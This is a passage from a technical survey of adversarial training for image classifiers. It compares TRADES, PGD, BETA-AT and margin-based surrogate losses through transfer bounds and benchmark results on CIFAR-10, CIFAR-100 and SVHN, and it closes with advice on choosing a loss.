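The boundary term does improve on the adversarial hinge risk in one way, because it is large whenever the attacker can reach both signs, however small the scores are. When the two classes are on the same ball and $f_n$ takes the scores $1/n$ and $-1/n$, the adversarial hinge risk of $f_n$ is within $1/n$ of the minimum. With $\lambda=1$, however, its TRADES objective is at least 2, while a constant score of 1 has an objective of 1.

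Zhang and colleagues tested the inequality on the MNIST digits 1 and 3, using the hinge loss and a budget of 0.1. The models had adversarial errors between 0.57% and 0.66%, and the two sides of the inequality differed by 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call these differences very small, but the bound is about twice the adversarial error. These digits are also easy to separate, so the experiment does not test the bound where the clean and adversarial minima differ.

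### Results on image datasets

Most experiments on adversarial training use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten categories. The attacker can typically change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, of its range. PGD, the usual attack, takes repeated gradient steps that increase the loss and returns to the allowed region after each step.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with standard adversarial training, which minimises the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed input. Under a 20-step PGD attack, a network trained with TRADES classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 47.0% for standard adversarial training. On clean images, accuracy was 84.9% with TRADES and 87.3% with standard adversarial training. With a smaller network, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from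 91.3% to 81.7%.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, compared TRADES with the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss, which is an ordinary loss at the clean input plus a penalty on changes in score differences. They trained wide residual networks for 400 epochs with a 10-step attack and no additional data. They tested each network with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and averaged the results over three runs.

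| Dataset | Gain in accuracy under attack | Gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network | at least 0.6 points | more than 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, largest network | 1.12 points | 2.54 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.29 points | 0.95 points |

The gains are consistent across datasets, and clean accuracy also improves. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of a better transfer bound, because the two methods use different penalties and the weight $\nu=1$ is below the value the theorem requires, which rises to about 10 for the hundred labels of CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 results used the exponent $\omega=0.4$, but Mao and colleagues report similar results for other common choices, including cross-entropy, so the exponent seems to matter little.

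Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) made a third comparison in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each with five attacks. A model's true accuracy under attack cannot exceed its accuracy against any one attack, so the table reports the lowest of the five. "Best" is the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy during training, and "last" is the version at the end. FGSM takes a single gradient step, MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently, and BETA-AT is their own method.

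| Training method | Clean, best (%) | Under attack, best (%) | Under attack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 83.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| MART | 78.8 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Apart from FGSM, the best versions are within two percentage points of each other, so the large advantage TRADES had in 2019 does not appear here. Whether TRADES or PGD training does better even depends on the attack. TRADES is 1.9 points ahead against a 40-step PGD attack but 1.0 point behind against the stronger APGD attack.

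Network size made a larger difference than the choice among these losses. Robey and colleagues also tested nine leading CIFAR-10 models published between 2021 and 2023, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 63.4% to 70.7%. Two came from the same 2023 paper, and the larger network scored 3.4 points higher.

The theory suggests why the losses differ so little. If the perturbations are too small for people to notice, people label the perturbed images about as well as the clean ones, so some classifier would have an adversarial error close to zero. On such data, every loss in the first section's list, convex or not, has a linear bound. A model with an adversarial error of 30% has an average adversarial cross-entropy of at least $0.3\ln2\approx0.21$, because every misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln2$. If the minimum adversarial cross-entropy is close to zero, the excess surrogate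 risk is therefore large. The problem would then be approximation, estimation or optimisation, and a loss with a better transfer bound would not solve it.

Simulations with linear models are a more direct test because the best possible classifier is known. In the examples from Bao and colleagues and from Awasthi and colleagues described earlier, suitable non-convex losses did better. But the weight vectors in those linear models had a fixed length, which limits the models' scores. This limit doesn't apply to a network that can scale its scores freely.

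### Flat regions, loose constants and imperfect attacks

The main practical objection to the adversarially consistent losses is that they are hard to optimise. Their gradient is zero or close to zero for badly misclassified inputs, which most need correcting. At margin −5, the logistic loss has a slope of about −0.99, the shifted sigmoid with $\tau=1$ has a slope of about −0.0025, and the ρ-margin loss has a slope of zero.

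In an experiment without an attacker, Mao and colleagues trained the same network with several losses, including cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the correct label. The mean absolute error has a linear transfer bound, while cross-entropy has a square-root bound, but the mean absolute error was less accurate on both datasets. It reached 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% for cross-entropy, and only 9.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.9%.

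Mao and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear bound's constant, which equals the number of labels, and to the difficulty of optimising the loss. A calculation supports the second reason. With 100 labels, an untrained network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient of the mean absolute error with respect to that label's score is about 100 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. With ten labels, it is only about ten times smaller.

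In the same experiment, the sum-exponential loss reached only 57.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, although its transfer bound has the same square-root form as cross-entropy's. The form of the bound is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when the surrogate risks differ.

Changing the loss during training partly answers the objection. A transfer bound depends only on the final function, not on how training found it, so one can start with cross-entropy until most inputs have positive margins, then switch to a ρ-margin or shifted sigmoid loss, whose gradients are largest near the decision boundary. Starting with a large $\rho$ and gradually reducing it has a similar effect. The second stage then starts where the gradients are useful, though the bounds do not show that it will find a better model.

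Loose constants are less of a concern than they were. The best constants for the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid are known, and both are close to 1 when $\tau$ is large. For convex losses, tuning the threshold avoids the large constants near ties. The estimation bounds are much looser, as the image example shows, so multiplying them by a better transfer constant would not give a useful number for a real network.

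The transfer bounds are useful before training, for choosing which loss to minimise. Neither bound is needed to check a finished model, since one can attack a held-out set and count the errors.

However, both the count and the training loss depend on the attack. The theory assumes the worst perturbation, which a real attack may miss. If the average loss the attack finds is 0.05 below the true maximum, the true excess surrogate risk can be 0.05 higher than measured. The transfer bound then has to include this shortfall.

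The shortfall can be large. In the experiment by Robey and colleagues, the final network trained with FGSM classified 94.2% of images correctly when FGSM was also the attack. Its accuracy was 1.5% against 10-step PGD and zero against APGD. Training had produced a network on which the single-step attack failed but stronger attacks succeeded. No transfer bound rules this out, because the loss measured with FGSM is not the adversarial surrogate risk.

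A flat loss makes both the attack and the training harder. If an input's margin is above $\rho$ throughout the region that the attack has explored, the ρ-margin loss is 0 there and its gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. With two labels, the attack can easily avoid this by minimising the margin directly, because every non-increasing loss is largest where the margin is smallest. Training can then apply the flat loss at the point the attack finds.

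### The non-zero-sum objection

Robey and colleagues argue that the usual formulation of adversarial training is flawed because the attacker and defender use the same surrogate loss. The defender can reasonably minimise an upper bound on the error, but an attacker that maximises this bound may not cause any errors.

Their example uses cross-entropy with $K$ labels. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability slightly above $1/K$ and every other label slightly below $1/K$, so the prediction is still correct. A second perturbation gives the correct label a probability slightly below 1/2 and one wrong label slightly above 1/2, so the prediction is wrong. With ten labels and probabilities for the correct label that differ from $1/K$ and 1/2 by 0.01, the first loss is $-\ln0.11\approx2.21$ and the second is $-\ln0.49\approx0.71$. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore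 chooses the first perturbation and misses the error.

In the BETA attack, the attacker instead maximises the difference between a wrong label's score and the correct label's score, over all wrong labels and all allowed perturbations. If the largest difference is positive, the attacker has found an error. If it is zero or negative, no allowed perturbation makes a wrong label score higher than the correct one. BETA searches separately for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest difference. In BETA-AT, the defender then minimises cross-entropy at that perturbation. The attacker and defender no longer optimise the same quantity, so the game is not zero-sum.

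The evidence for the BETA attack is good. On the nine leading models, BETA with 30 steps gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, which runs for 100 steps with five restarts. However, APGD-T, an older attack that also targets each wrong label, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine. The results therefore support targeting wrong labels one at a time more than BETA in particular. The number of searches per image also grows with the number of labels, from nine on CIFAR-10 to 99 on CIFAR-100.

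The clearest benefit for training is stability. Models trained with PGD lose about four points of accuracy under attack between their best and last checkpoints (robust overfitting), while BETA-AT's accuracy hardly changes. Robey and colleagues attribute this stability to a proper objective for the attacker. But the comparison does not establish that the objective is the cause, because BETA-AT also performs several times as many gradient calculations. The best PGD checkpoint is also about as accurate under attack as BETA-AT with the same number of steps.

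The objection does not apply to the transfer bounds when there are only two labels. Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, a decreasing function of the margin, so the perturbation with the highest loss also has the smallest margin and causes an error if any perturbation does.

With more than two labels, surrogate training still keeps some guarantees. A wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln2$. If the largest loss an attack can reach on an input is below $\ln2$, no attack on that input can succeed. A correct prediction can have a loss of up to $\ln K$, about 2.3 for ten labels, so a loss between $\ln2$ and $\ln K$ doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. The objection that surrogate training loses its guarantees therefore applies to inputs on which the network is uncertain among several labels.

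Convex losses are still inconsistent under BETA-AT. With two labels, BETA-AT and standard adversarial training choose the same perturbation and minimise the same loss, so every counterexample for convex losses applies to both. Robey and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of BETA, using the consistency results of Frank and Niles-Weed, to future work. BETA and adversarially consistent losses address different problems and can be combined by using a margin-based attack to find the perturbation and a consistent loss to train on it.

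### Which loss to use

The choice of loss depends first on whether inputs with different labels are close enough for the attacker to move them to the same point. A partial check is to match training examples that have opposite labels and are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, as described earlier. A large matching is evidence that some errors are unavoidable, but an empty one is only weak evidence against this, especially when the inputs have many features.

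If the classes are separable under attack, the bounds give no reason to avoid convex losses. The excess error is at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by $\phi(0)$, so it makes sense to choose the loss that training can bring closest to zero, which for deep networks is usually cross-entropy. It is then better to work on a stronger attack during training, a larger model or more data than on the loss. This advice assumes that the model can reach large margins. If limits on the weights prevent that, a ρ-margin loss with $\rho$ below the reachable margin can find an error-free classifier that a loss requiring a larger margin misses.

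If the classes overlap or the labels are noisy, and the threshold has to stay at 0, the bounds favour the ρ-margin loss or a shifted sigmoid with $\tau$ around 2. These losses have linear bounds for all data, while a convex loss may leave an excess error that training cannot remove. They are harder to train because they have flat regions where the gradient is small or zero, so it makes sense to start from a model trained with cross-entropy and to choose perturbations that minimize the margin instead of maximizing the loss. A convex loss is still reasonable when near-ties are rare after the attack, but its guarantee is then weaker for the same excess surrogate risk.

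Convex losses are again a good choice on any data when there are two labels and the threshold can be adjusted after training. At the best threshold, the hinge loss and smooth losses that are linear around margin 0 guarantee an excess error of at most half the excess surrogate risk. For the logistic loss, the bound scales with the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Choosing the threshold requires held-out examples and an attack strong enough to find the worst scores. This approach would suit a medical screening model that outputs a single risk score, since its users need to set a threshold anyway.

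With more than two labels, there is no single threshold to tune. On overlapping data, the adversarial comp-sum losses built from the ρ-margin loss have the best guarantees, though these depend on the minimizability gap. Their smooth version is easier to train and did better than TRADES in the 2023 experiments, but its bound can stay well above zero on noisy data. For image benchmarks where people can still recognise every perturbed image, cross-entropy with a strong attack is still a reasonable default.
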